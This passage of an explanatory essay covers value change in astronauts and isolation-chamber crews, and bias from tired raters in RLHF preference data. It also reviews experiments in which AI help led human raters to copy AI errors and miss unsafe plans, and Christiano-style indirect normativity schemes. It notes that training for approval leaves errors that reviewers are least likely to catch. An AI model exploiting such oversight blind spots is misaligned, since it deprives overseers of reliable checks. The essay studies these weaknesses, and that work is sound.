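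His ranking has changed only if the new order lasts and holds in different situations. By the following spring the tooth is fine, he has forgotten about the pool, and he still regularly chooses overtime over his mother.

A person endorses a change if they would approve of it when informed and no longer under the condition that produced it. If he leaves the job and feels ashamed of how he treated her, his ranking had changed but he does not endorse the change. He might endorse it if he had realised that she preferred to call a plumber.

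Researchers do not always distinguish lasting changes in values from temporary ones. In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin count any change in how people rate or rank a value on a questionnaire, even a temporary one, as value change. By that definition, a reported change in values may reflect only what people were thinking about that day.

### Twelve men in orbit

Sandal and Smith were the first to track astronauts' values with a standard questionnaire during real missions. Their twelve participants were all men, aged 40 to 54, and ten had been in space before. They completed the questionnaire about 60 days before launch, every month in orbit, and 7 to 10 days after landing.

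Their rankings before and after the mission were much the same. Universalism came first, followed by benevolence and tradition, with power and hedonism at the bottom. Only power moved noticeably, rising from last place to just above hedonism. Ten of the men had flown before, so any lasting effect of a first flight would already have influenced their "before" answers. The stable ranking is therefore weak evidence about what a first flight does.

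During the missions, benevolence fell and then recovered, while hedonism and power rose and then declined. Sandal and Smith numbered the sessions from 1 to 9 and fitted a curve to each value. The curve for benevolence is −0.21*t* + 0.02*t*² plus a constant, where *t* is the session number. It falls by 0.36 points between sessions 1 and 5, or about 0.6 standard deviations (SD = 0.59), and reaches its lowest point at *t* = 5.25.

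These figures are imprecise because Sandal and Smith report the coefficients to only two decimal places. The 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, and the formula multiplies it by the square of the session number. Given the rounding of both coefficients, the fall between sessions 1 and 5 could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.50 points (0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations), and the low point could come anywhere between sessions 4.1 and 7.2. Sandal and Smith, who had the unrounded figures, put the low point around the midpoint of the mission.

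The same calculation for three of the values gives these changes, with the range due to rounding in brackets:

| Value | Change from session 1 to 5 | Change from session 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | −0.36 (−0.50 to −0.22) | −0.08 (−0.52 to +0.36) |
| Power | +0.64 (+0.50 to +0.78) | +0.64 (+0.20 to +1.08) |
| Hedonism | +0.28 (+0.14 to +0.42) | −0.08 (−0.52 to +0.36) |

The ranges exclude ordinary statistical uncertainty, so the total uncertainty is larger. Even so, power followed a different pattern from the other two. Its fitted curve peaks at about session 7 and hardly declines after that, which is consistent with its higher rank after landing.

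The men continued to care more about each other than about status. Averaged over all sessions, benevolence scored 0.53 and power −0.74. If the men answered about equally often in every session, the curves imply that the gap between the two values narrowed from about two points before launch to about one point in mid-mission, which is a large change in emphasis.

Sandal and Smith ran two tests for each of the ten values, one for a straight trend and one for a bend. Seven of the twenty results were significant at the 5 per cent level, where chance alone would produce about one. However, their model assumes that everyone's scores follow a curve of the same shape, though each man can start from his own level. The men's answers varied widely, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the model's, and a few men with deep dips could account for much of the average curve.

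The timing of the dip also has an awkward explanation. About every three months, a capsule took three of the station's six people home, another brought three replacements, and a new commander took over. This happened near the middle of the men's stays. Benevolence concerns the people one is often with, and newcomers had just replaced three of each man's five crewmates. Sandal and Smith suggest that the men may have been competing for position in the new group, which would also explain the rise in power. A smooth curve cannot show whether benevolence declined gradually or dropped in the week the capsule left. (The low is also close to where believers in the disputed third-quarter effect would expect one.)

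The study had no control group, and Sandal and Smith do not report mood scores alongside the values, so a change in mood could account for some of the dip. The men also described themselves, and astronauts who want to fly again have reason to be careful about what they admit. This caution probably had more effect on another part of the questionnaire, where the men rated how much their crew differed on eight of the values and how much tension this caused. They reported little tension, but for seven of the eight values, men who saw larger differences reported more of it. Differences in values may cause tension, but a man who is tired of cleaning up after a crewmate may also start to suspect that the crewmate has the wrong values.

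### Crews in sealed chambers

If the crew change caused the dip in benevolence, the dip should not appear in crews whose members stay the same. The same six men lived in the Moscow chambers for 105 days in 2009, during the Mars-105 simulated mission. Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver (2011), in *Personal values and crew compatibility*, found that the crew's average scores for benevolence, achievement and universalism all fell over six sessions, with correlations with time between −0.81 and −0.89. A correlation shows how steady a trend is rather than how large, so an average that fell by a hundredth of a point every month would have a correlation of −1. With six sessions, a correlation of −0.81 is only just statistically significant.

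The interviews after Mars-105 are more helpful than the correlations. Two of the men refused some of the food and lost a lot of weight (more than ten kilograms, by one account). Hedonism scores rose among the men who had trouble with the food. A hungry man who rates pleasure more highly is probably thinking about food, so his rating is not good evidence that he now cares more about pleasure in general.

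The fall in benevolence is harder to explain by mood. It came in the last 35 days, when the crew planned its own work and messages between the crew and mission control took twenty minutes each way. Most of the men described this period as calmer, and several were relieved to hear less from mission control. But by then the organisers had given the two men different food while the other four kept to the old menu, which caused resentment. The mission was also nearly over.

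Benevolence also fell in Mars-500, where the crew again stayed the same. *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars* (Sandal and Bye, 2015) reports that tradition and stimulation fell too, while self-direction rose. A conference paper, *Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions* (Sandal, Smith and colleagues, 2019), compares the two chamber crews with the astronauts and concludes that benevolence fell in all three groups. It also reports that self-direction rose in both chambers, but the published correlation for Mars-105 is −0.61, a fall that was not significant. Benevolence is therefore the only value with a consistent result across the three groups, and a change of crew cannot explain its fall in the chambers.

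*Personal value diversity in confinement and isolation* (Ma, Sandal and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite pattern in a Chinese crew of four who spent 180 days in a chamber. The crew placed steadily less importance on power, and benevolence was higher in the last phase than in the first, though universalism was lower. Ma and colleagues suggest that the crew adjusted their values to suit life in a small group. That makes sense, since four people who cannot get away from each other have good reason to be considerate. But Sandal and Smith think the astronauts' change in the other direction may also have been a useful adjustment. An explanation that fits both a rise and a fall is hard to test, and with only one crew of four, the difference may come from culture, personality or chance.

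### Memoirs and interviews

In earlier work, the psychologist Peter Suedfeld and his colleagues counted references to values in astronauts' memoirs, speeches and media interviews. According to Sandal and Smith's summary, many astronauts mentioned universalism during and after their flights. In another study, retired astronauts looking back on their careers described a greater appreciation of life and referred more to power and self-direction.

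Texts and questionnaires can give quite different rankings of values. *Universal values, coping strategies, and motive images of astronauts* (Brcic, 2009) analysed interviews, journals and oral histories from 46 astronauts on the International Space Station and found that they mentioned achievement most. Achievement scored below average in Sandal and Smith's questionnaires. Both results may be accurate, because journalists are likely to ask astronauts about their accomplishments and unlikely to ask about family traditions. Smith, Sandal and colleagues reviewed 16 articles on isolated and extreme settings in *A systematic review of personal values research* and also found that rankings varied with the method.

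Both methods do show that power becomes more important after a flight. Suedfeld attributes this to returning astronauts thinking about what the mission could do for their careers. If he is right, the astronauts' modest fame on returning caused this change, and isolation had little to do with it.

### Two routes to a changed value

Bardi and Goodwin observe that values normally resist change. People remember events that fit their values, reinterpret those that don't, and seldom think about their values. Something in a person's surroundings has to start a change, and it can do so in two ways.

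On the automatic route, a cue brings certain values to mind without the person noticing. In one experiment that Bardi and Goodwin describe, Chinese participants who spoke fluent English filled in a values survey in either Chinese or English. Those who answered in English gave more weight to individualistic values. (Sandal and Smith's astronauts all answered in their native languages, so this could not have affected them.) On the effortful route, something makes the person think about a value and question it. People can resist at this point, and often do when they feel someone is trying to persuade them.

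Either route usually produces only a temporary change. The change lasts if the same cue returns every day, as a new language does for an immigrant, or if the person keeps encountering reminders of the same doubt. Occasionally one long conversation is enough to make it last. A winter at a polar station could change a person's values by both routes, since the surroundings hardly vary and the person has plenty of time to think.

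New circumstances can also make a goal impossible to pursue, and people tend to downgrade such goals. Sandal and Smith present this as the second of the two routes, but Bardi and Goodwin themselves treat adapting to new circumstances as one of five influences on values, which can work by either route. The other four are cues, identifying with a group, wanting to be consistent, and direct persuasion.

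Bardi and Goodwin make an exception for values based on basic needs, above all security, which become more important when people are deprived of them. Finnish students valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This exception is reasonable, but it makes the theory easy to fit to any result. Hedonism rose when the Mars-105 crew disliked their food, and benevolence fell when crews could do little for anyone outside. The theory can explain the rise as an unmet need and the fall as giving up on an unreachable goal, but it could also have explained the opposite results. To test it, researchers would have to predict before a mission which values deprivation will strengthen.

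Things other than isolation also change people's circumstances. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (2009), a two-year study of ordinary Australians, found that people who went through more life-changing events also showed more change in their values. The values of someone who spent a year at home with a new baby and a new job might therefore have changed as much as those of someone who spent the year in an isolation chamber.

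### Half an hour in ordinary surroundings

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 experiments designed to change people's values. In one thirty-minute task, students read about the benefits of caring for others, ticked off kind things they had done, described one such occasion, and wrote an essay to convince other people that kindness is important. A control group did similar exercises about personality.

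In the first experiment, with 36 students, the task raised the importance they placed on caring for others by about half a standard deviation (0.53). The astronauts' benevolence fell by a similar amount (0.6) over several months, but the studies had different designs, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Students who had just written an essay praising kindness may also have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted. However, in another group of 58, an effect of 0.43 remained four weeks later, and students in a further experiment became more likely to help others.

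Smaller interventions can also change people's values. Seeing ten pictures associated with Western or Chinese culture changed the scores of students who knew both cultures by about 0.4 standard deviations. In a German experiment, teenagers watched scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who gives away his savings and heads for Alaska. Afterwards, they valued universalism more, and tradition, conformity and security less.

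Most participants in these experiments were students, and Russo and colleagues warn that unsuccessful attempts may have gone unpublished. Few of the researchers checked whether the changes lasted. One who did found that, after three months, the increase remained for only three of the values he studied.

Russo and colleagues concluded in their review that adapting to new circumstances is the most effective way to change values, because the Chinese chamber study had by far the largest effects of those they included, at around two standard deviations. But that study had four participants and no control group, so it is a poor basis for comparing methods. The short tasks can change scores on a values questionnaire by half a standard deviation in a single afternoon in the classroom, so a change of that size does not show that anything drastic has happened to a person.

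### Which answer has authority?

Before leaving for a year at a polar station, a doctor says that her friends matter more to her than her research. In August, in the middle of the polar night, she puts research first. Three months after her return, she again puts her friends first, though by a smaller margin. Someone who wants to act on her values has to decide which of the three answers to use.

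The answer she gave before leaving has the advantage of coming from her normal life. But normal life also influences people, and she gave that answer in a week of farewell dinners, before she knew what she would learn that year. Russo and colleagues note that people are generally satisfied with their values, so her earlier self would probably object to almost any change. If we always deferred to that objection, nobody could learn from experience that they had cared too much about the wrong thing.

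In August she had more time to think and fewer people trying to influence her. Some proposals for AI systems rely on an imagined person in seclusion for these reasons. But from Antarctica she could do very little for her friends, and people tend to care less about goals they cannot pursue. Her August answer may therefore reflect what was possible at the station more than what she finds important. It is still the best guide to decisions about August, so the station leader should use it, rather than what she said before she left, to decide whether to organise a party or leave her alone with her data.

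After her return she knows both ways of living and can see her friends again. This is the main reason to define endorsed change as change a person would approve of afterwards. But the circumstances of her return can also affect her judgment. The astronauts in Sandal and Smith's study gave their last answers within ten days of landing, when they were recovering and much in demand. It would be better to ask several times over the following year and give more weight to answers that stay the same.

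A harder problem is that a change can itself lead a person to approve of it. Suppose the doctor came home indifferent to her friends and content to be so. She is informed, she has left the station, and she approves, so the change passes the test. But her contentment may also be an effect of the year away. The definition works well when the condition's effects wear off, but not when they last and also change what the person approves of.

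Her reasons can help us judge how much weight to give the change. Perhaps she realised in August that two of her friendships consisted entirely of her doing favours, and she still thinks so after seeing both people again. If she had explained this to herself before she left, she might well have been convinced. If she can say only that she stopped thinking about her friends, the change deserves much less weight. The cause of a change isn't enough to decide this, because a woman who has gone hungry may care more about feeding people for the rest of her life, and she may have learned something true from being hungry.

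Before leaving, she could also write down which changes she would welcome and which she would regard as damage. Her earlier view would then count without being decisive. If her earlier and later selves would still disagree after considering each other's reasons, as an ambitious lawyer and the nun she became might, a questionnaire can't settle which is right. It would then be safer to leave the question open than to accept the latest answer.

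Bardi and Goodwin cite experiments in which people changed their values simply because a researcher asked them to explain why they held them. This happened mainly with values they had no ready arguments for. An interview about whether someone endorses a change in their values may therefore produce another change.

None of the crew studies directly asked whether people endorsed the changes in their values. The astronauts' benevolence recovered, but that does not mean they regretted the dip. Some may have needed distance from the others in mid-mission and might defend that today. Their greater interest in power persisted after landing, but they may not have been proud of it. *Positive psychological outcomes of spaceflight* comes closest to providing evidence of endorsement. It surveyed 175 people who had been in space. All 39 who replied reacted positively to the experience, and respondents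 reported changes in their attitudes and behaviour. However, the other 136 did not reply, and those who enjoyed the flight may not have approved of every change that followed it.

A better study would show each astronaut his answers from before, during and after the mission, perhaps a year after it ended. The researchers would tell him what was happening when he gave them, including the food and the crew changes, and ask which answers he would want someone to use when deciding on his behalf. They would also need to show some of the men their answers without the dates, because a man who remembers being miserable in month four might reject whatever he said then.

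## How a rater's condition gets into a model's training

The choices a rater makes on a bad day can still influence a model after she has slept well and changed her mind. Such effects can outlast those seen in astronauts. When researchers measure a drop in an astronaut's concern for his crewmates over a few months, that drop may be gone by the time he lands.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains how a rater's condition could affect a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The paper distinguishes the conditions of the work, such as workload and what raters have to read, from the state those conditions produce in a rater.

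### Four reasons for the same choice

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. One reply is short and says yes. The other takes four paragraphs to explain that it depends on the tablets and that she should ask a pharmacist. Four raters pick the short reply.

Anna prefers short replies on every subject, which is a lasting trait. Ben disagrees with raters who prefer the long reply, because he thinks worried people stop reading after two sentences. Carla meant to pick the long reply and clicked on the wrong one, which is a random error. David usually prefers careful replies, but he has read two hundred of them since lunch and can't face another four paragraphs, so his is the only one of the four choices that comes from the rater's state.

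The developers receive four identical labels. They could learn more by asking the same question again on other days. Anna and Ben would probably pick the short reply again, and Ben could explain why. Carla would pick the long one. David would pick the long one in the morning and the short one late in the day. Repeating the question can still miss a state that lasts for months. Until a new baby sleeps through the night, a tired parent may look like a rater who simply dislikes long replies.

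A choice that depends on the rater's state isn't always a mistake. Most people who ask what to do with leftover rice may be tired and hungry, so David's late-afternoon preference for short replies may be a good guide to what they want. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise the question of whose preferences, and in what state, training should target, which can't be answered with their mathematics. In the ibuprofen example, the careful reply is better because the short one could harm someone.

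### From choices to rewards

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for comparing things in pairs. Each reply has a score, and the chance that a rater picks the first of two replies depends on the difference *d* between their scores:

chance of picking the first reply = 1/(1 + exp(−*d*))

If two replies have equal scores, a rater has a 50 per cent chance of choosing either one. A difference of 1 raises the chance of choosing the higher-scored reply to 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. The standard method assumes one fixed difference for each pair of replies and treats disagreement between raters as noise around it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk instead let the difference depend on the rater's state. The developers don't know which state each rater was in, so they fit the reward model to the average of everyone's choices.

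For illustration, suppose the difference in favour of the careful reply is +0.2 for rested raters and −0.4 for tired ones. Rested raters then pick the careful reply 55.0 per cent of the time and tired raters 40.1 per cent. If a share *f* of the labels comes from tired raters, the careful reply gets 55.0 − 14.9*f* per cent of the votes, and it loses its majority when *f* reaches 0.336, or about a third. The preference reverses while most labels still come from rested raters because tired raters favour the short reply more strongly than rested raters favour the careful one.

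The next stage of training can turn this small change in the votes into a large change in behaviour. Developers train the language model to produce replies with high scores, but penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by exp(*d*/λ), where *d* is now the difference in the reward model's scores and λ is the strength of the penalty. The last column of the table assumes that λ is 0.1 and that the model could give only these two replies, which were equally likely before training.

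| Labels from tired raters | Votes for the careful reply | Reward model's score difference | Trained model gives the careful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |
| 20% | 52% | +0.08 | 69% |
| 40% | 49% | −0.04 | 41% |
| 60% | 46% | −0.16 | 17% |
| 100% | 40% | −0.40 | 2% |

When the share of tired labels rises from zero to 40 per cent, the careful reply loses only six points in the vote, but the share of the time the trained model gives that reply falls from 88 to 41 per cent. Training amplifies rested preferences too. With no tired labels, it turned a 55 per cent vote for the careful reply into a model that gives it 88 per cent of the time. A stronger penalty would reduce both effects.

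In real training, one reward model has to fit many pairs at once, so it may not learn the preference for any one pair exactly. Developers also train in several rounds with different raters, and later rounds may weaken or reverse what the model learned earlier. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not know how large the effect is in practice.

### Why more labels do not help

Developers often deal with unreliable labels by collecting more of them, which works against random error. If 40 per cent of the labels came from tired raters who picked at random, the careful reply would still get 53 per cent of the votes. With enough labels, the developers would detect that majority.

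Collecting more labels does not help if tiredness pushes raters in one direction. With 40 per cent of labels from the tired raters in the example, the careful reply gets 49 per cent of the labels on average. A sample of 100 labels would still show a majority for it by chance nearly 40 per cent of the time. With 10,000 labels, that would happen less than 3 per cent of the time, so the extra labels would make the developers more certain of the wrong answer.

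Checking how often raters agree does not reveal the shift either. Two rested raters in the example agree 50.5 per cent of the time and two tired ones 51.9 per cent, because the tired raters' preference is stronger. A manager who kept the labels with the highest agreement would, if anything, favour the tired raters. Developers also test reward models on labels left out of training, but a model that had learned the shift would pass if the same raters had produced those labels in the same state.

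### When raters are wrong together

Raters' states may also be correlated, because people who work for the same company may have the same deadlines and read the same upsetting material. Even without a shift in the average, this correlation makes a large set of labels less informative than it looks.

The usual correction for *n* labels from one group is to divide *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two labels. Even a correlation as small as 0.05 reduces 1,000 labels to the equivalent of 1,000/50.95, or about 20, independent ones. More labels from the same group would hardly help, because the corrected number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20.

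Suppose everyone in an office is rested on half of the days and tired on the other half. The careful reply gets 61 per cent of the votes on rested days and 39 per cent on tired days, which produces a correlation of 0.05 between labels from the same day. If all 1,000 labels come from one day, they mainly show whether the raters were rested or tired. The same number of labels from five unrelated groups of 200 would provide as much information as about 91 independent labels, and from fifty groups of 20, as much as about 513.

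Spreading the work over many days and offices therefore protects against an unlucky sample, but not against a shift in the average. If raters everywhere are tired 40 per cent of the time, a perfectly spread sample will give a precise estimate of the average of their tired and rested judgments combined. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use illustrative correlations of 0.1 and 0.2, but nobody has measured the correlation among raters who compare AI outputs.

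Raters could make the same mistakes even when they are rested and work in different countries, because some biases are common to people generally. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists several that psychologists have found. An irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, a number they have just seen can influence their estimates, and they often stop searching once they find something good enough.

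Shared mistakes also matter when several people check the same system for safety. Suppose five reviewers each have a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If they all have the same blind spot, the chance is one in ten. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adds that training for human approval makes the problem worse, because the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but the argument also applies to a chatbot whose training rewards answers that raters like.

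### A hypothesis and a plan to test it

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and an audit plan, but they have not measured the effect. They suspect that raters under long emotional strain come to prefer replies that comfort the user immediately and unconditionally but delay practical help. They make five predictions and contrast them with what they would expect if developers had trained for a warm tone overall.

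| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The more distressing material raters have read, the more they prefer unconditional comfort | Their preferences stay the same over time |
| Models show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness | Models are equally warm on all prompts |
| Models trained with different raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | They differ just as much on neutral prompts |
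| With distressed users, affected models offer much more comfort than practical help | They balance the two |
| When a user mentions suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to offer support | They tend to give a standard refusal |

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The others are about how finished models behave, which could have many causes. A developer with well-rested raters would presumably still want a chatbot to be warmer to a widow than to someone asking for a unit conversion, so warmth that varies by topic is weak evidence that the raters were under strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that deliberate design could also produce it.

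The direction of the predicted change is also uncertain. The Mars-500 crew tended to rate new unpleasant pictures as less unpleasant late in their confinement. If strain dulls raters in a similar way, they may care less about emotional tone. That would still be a rater state effect, but only testing the third prediction could detect it, because the other four are based on the assumption that strain makes raters favour comfort.

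The labels themselves would be a better test. If companies record who gave each label and when, auditors can check whether a rater's choices change within a session or after a run of prompts about abuse or self-harm, and whether many raters change at once. The hypothesis loses support if choices stay stable once auditors account for the topic, the version of the model and changes to the instructions, or if nobody's choices drift within a session. Drift alone would not prove the hypothesis. The students who labelled tweets in Setswana, for example, agreed less and less over time, but that does not show that tiredness pushed them all in one direction.

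Strain could affect a rater's labels in two ways, which would produce different patterns in the data. A rater who moderates violent content in the morning may still be affected by it when she compares chatbot replies in the afternoon, in which case her choices should depend on her earlier assignments. If the replies themselves are upsetting, her choices should change during the session as she reads more of them.

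Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot study that outsiders could do. They would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tülu 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training, and measure how much each version comforts and redirects the user. But GPT-4o, another AI model, judged the new comparisons used in preference training. The pilot can therefore show whether the measures work and perhaps whether a style can pass from one model to another, but it can't show that tired people caused the style. An experiment that gave the same raters equivalent pairs of replies to judge after rest and after strain would be much more informative, though it would need ethical review.

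### Experiments on human judges

People use their judgment to choose training data, compare replies, audit finished systems and supervise them in use. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call the psychology of these judgments "strikingly under-examined" in *AI alignment is a human problem*. The best experiments so far look at how people judge once an AI has given its answer.

Recchia and colleagues chose questions that most people could do little better than guess at without help. The questions covered surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. In one experiment, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for about seven minutes per question. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who talked to it were right 69 per cent of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Those who first read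 arguments for both sides were right 73 per cent of the time, which was not clearly different from the model's score.

The main experiment gave people more time and money. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain answered 48 questions, for at least $17.50 each. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model, which they knew was usually but not always right, and rated their confidence in it. They then researched the question online for about twenty minutes and rated their confidence again. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73 per cent with it and 74 per cent without.

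People became more confident on average after doing their research, even when the AI was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of the experiment, which paid $15 extra for most correct answers. Many participants took a lack of contradicting evidence as support for the AI's answer. One concluded that the AI was right after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer".

That reasoning can be sensible. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 25 are wrong, and a search finds contradictions for ten of the wrong answers and four of the right ones. Of the 86 answers without a contradiction, 71 are right. Someone who finds no contradiction should therefore raise her confidence from 75 to 83 per cent, although the AI will sometimes be wrong. If she finds one, she should lower her confidence to 29 per cent. Averaged over the 25 wrong answers, her confidence should fall to about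 61 per cent. In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose, so people probably gave too much weight to evidence for the AI's answers or overlooked evidence against them.

Recchia and colleagues favour confirmation bias as the explanation. This is plausible, but the experiment included only twelve wrong answers. The model may have got those questions wrong because the most accessible material about them is misleading, and that material could also have misled the participants. That would be another case of shared error, this time between a person and the AI she is checking.

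Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer. They were right 73 per cent of the time, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, beating all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. Seeing the AI's answer may have pulled both good and bad researchers towards the AI's own score of 75 per cent, though ten people are too few to be sure.

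Shi and colleagues found a similar problem in a much larger study of 35,613 judgments by 416 raters. They tested two kinds of help. In one, raters saw possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model. In the other, Google's Gemini model divided the question into smaller ones and suggested answers where its confidence was high. The table compares panels that had each kind of help with panels that had none.

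| Change in panel accuracy (percentage points) | Possible answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | −0.8 | +2.0 |
| Questions the AI got right | +7.3 | +11.5 |
| Questions the AI got wrong | −16.1 | −14.4 |
| Recognising detailed unsafe plans | −8.5 | −4.8 |

With Sonnet's help, panels gained about 190 correct answers on questions Sonnet had got right and lost about 220 on questions it had got wrong, changes that mostly cancel out in the overall figures. The losses matter more for oversight, because a person who is right only when the AI is right cannot correct the AI's mistakes. Raters with help also recognised more of the safe plans as safe, so they may have become more willing to approve plans in general rather than worse at telling safe plans from unsafe ones.

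The help often left raters little to do. On one set of factual questions, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the smaller answers. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, raters seldom picked the right one. On a test of detecting lies by AI models, they picked it in 11 per cent of such cases.

The comparisons are only observational, because Shi and colleagues collected the judgments with and without help in separate studies during July and August 2026 and can't show that they assigned people at random. The groups may have differed in skill or in the time of day they worked. Errors in processing the data can also easily distort such comparisons. In an early version of the analysis, the software discarded a quarter of the unaided raters' answers on one dataset because the raters had typed them in an unexpected format, which made one kind of help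 look much better than it was.

Neither team varied isolation or confinement, or measured how tired people were. Their results show that, under ordinary conditions, people who have seen an AI's answer can make the same mistakes it made, but not whether tired or lonely raters would do so more often. The pathologists working against a countdown seemed to rely slightly more on the AI.

### When and how raters work

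The people in these experiments were not working under the worst conditions. Shi and colleagues paid $15 for about an hour. Recchia and colleagues paid well, let people work at their own pace over several weeks, and allowed substitutes. At least one participant passed the work to someone else.

Commercial rating can be much less comfortable. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a woman it calls Katya, who turned to rating after AI automated much of her marketing work. Her first project for Mercor, a company that sells training data, stopped without warning after two days. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Afraid of losing this job too, she rated chatbot conversations, partly on whether the tone was suitable, until she had to sleep.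 Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry about labels like the last ones she gave that night.

Other accounts suggest that her situation is not unusual. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people with full-time jobs who do this work in their off-hours. Someone who starts rating after a day at the office may already be tired at the first label. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers, lists time pressure, unclear standards, unpaid training and a lack of mental health protections among their problems, but also says that workers value the flexibility. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes similar conditions. Journalists and unions look for people with complaints, so these accounts can't show what is typical.

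Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate violent or abusive content rather than from people who compare chatbot replies. Companies rarely disclose how many people do both, what they read before a session or how long they work. In the ibuprofen example, the result depends on whether tired raters supply more than a third of the labels, but outsiders cannot estimate that share for real models.

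## Schemes built on an imagined person who deliberates

The designer of an imagined person decides how long she has to think, what she remembers, who keeps her company and where she is. Each of these decisions can affect what she concludes. Nobody has to investigate her conditions, because the designer sets them, whereas outsiders can't find out how tired the raters behind a chatbot were.

The general approach is indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. For example, a man writing his will could list the charities that should get his money, or he could tell his executor to spend it as his sister would advise after a year of reading about charities. The executor then has to make his best guess about what she would conclude, even if she never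 does the reading, and his guess should improve as he learns more about her.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good I would judge that world to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The definition doesn't specify the process, so the imagined person might have a year or a weekend, and might read alone or argue with friends every evening.

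### One person and an unlimited computer

The AI researcher Paul Christiano worked out one such process in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The designer first records enough about a particular person's brain to define a mathematical model of it, then defines a situation in which this simulated person has a computer with unlimited speed and memory. She can run any program for as long as she likes, then outputs a number, which the AI tries to maximize. She could simulate worlds like ours, see what the AI did in them, and base the number on that.

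No such computer could exist, but the AI only has to reason about what the person would do. For example, it might work out that she would give a low number to a world full of torture, however long she thought.

A commenter on Christiano's forum post about the idea, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, doubts that an AI could get even that far. Suppose the designer replaced the brain data with a scrambled code that only an astronomically long search could decode. The definition would still specify the same person. We would still know that she objects to torture, because we know she is human, but the AI could not learn this from the definition. Someone replied that the AI could ask people. The commenter then wondered how anyone would answer, since we don't know how to define "torture" in terms the AI could use.

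Another commenter was more worried about the person, and asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped and shut in a box for life to answer one obvious moral question, such as whether to cure a man of cancer. Christiano might grow resentful, become mentally ill after ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. Entertainment might distract him from the question or change his values. If the simulation ended as soon as he answered, he might think mostly about his approaching death.

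Christiano replied that the person would have an unlimited computer, so her first projects would probably include making herself an extremely pleasant place to work and creating a community of copies of herself or simulations of other people. This is a good answer to the worry that she would be a miserable prisoner, but she would have to design the place and choose the company while she was still alone, and her early choices could affect all the later ones. One commenter thought it far too hard for one person to create a productive society while keeping her own values from drifting. Another expected her to start with an attractive companion and never get back to the question. Her companions might also be less useful to her than ordinary friends, because she could edit or replace anyone who disagreed with her.

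Christiano himself pointed out that her values might also change once she realised that her situation was hypothetical, as anyone who found herself next to an infinitely powerful computer soon would. She might then change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter, since she would be one. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, added that she might turn out to be selfish and direct the AI to serve her and her simulated friends rather than the living people who built it.

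*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects to the whole plan because it leaves the hard work to simulated people, when researchers could study how humans make decisions and work out the ideal version themselves. Christiano defends the plan by arguing that a catastrophe may be close, so it makes sense to leave as much of the philosophy as possible to someone under less time pressure. This is reasonable if time pressure is the main difference between the imagined person and us, but the objections about boxes, companions and hypothetical people all suggest that there would be other differences.

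### Fifteen minutes at a time

A person who thinks for only fifteen minutes has no time to go mad in a box. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, which mostly reviews Christiano's later work, describes how people could solve long problems in sessions of that length. Ought, a research organisation, writes *H* for a worker with fifteen minutes, *x* for the task and *n* for the number of sessions. After a chain of three sessions, the final answer is:

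f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The formula works from the inside out. The first worker gets the task, a blank starting point ("init") and the number of sessions remaining, which is 2. The second gets the task, the number 1 and whatever the first wrote. The third gets the task, the number 0 and the second worker's work, and has to give the final answer.

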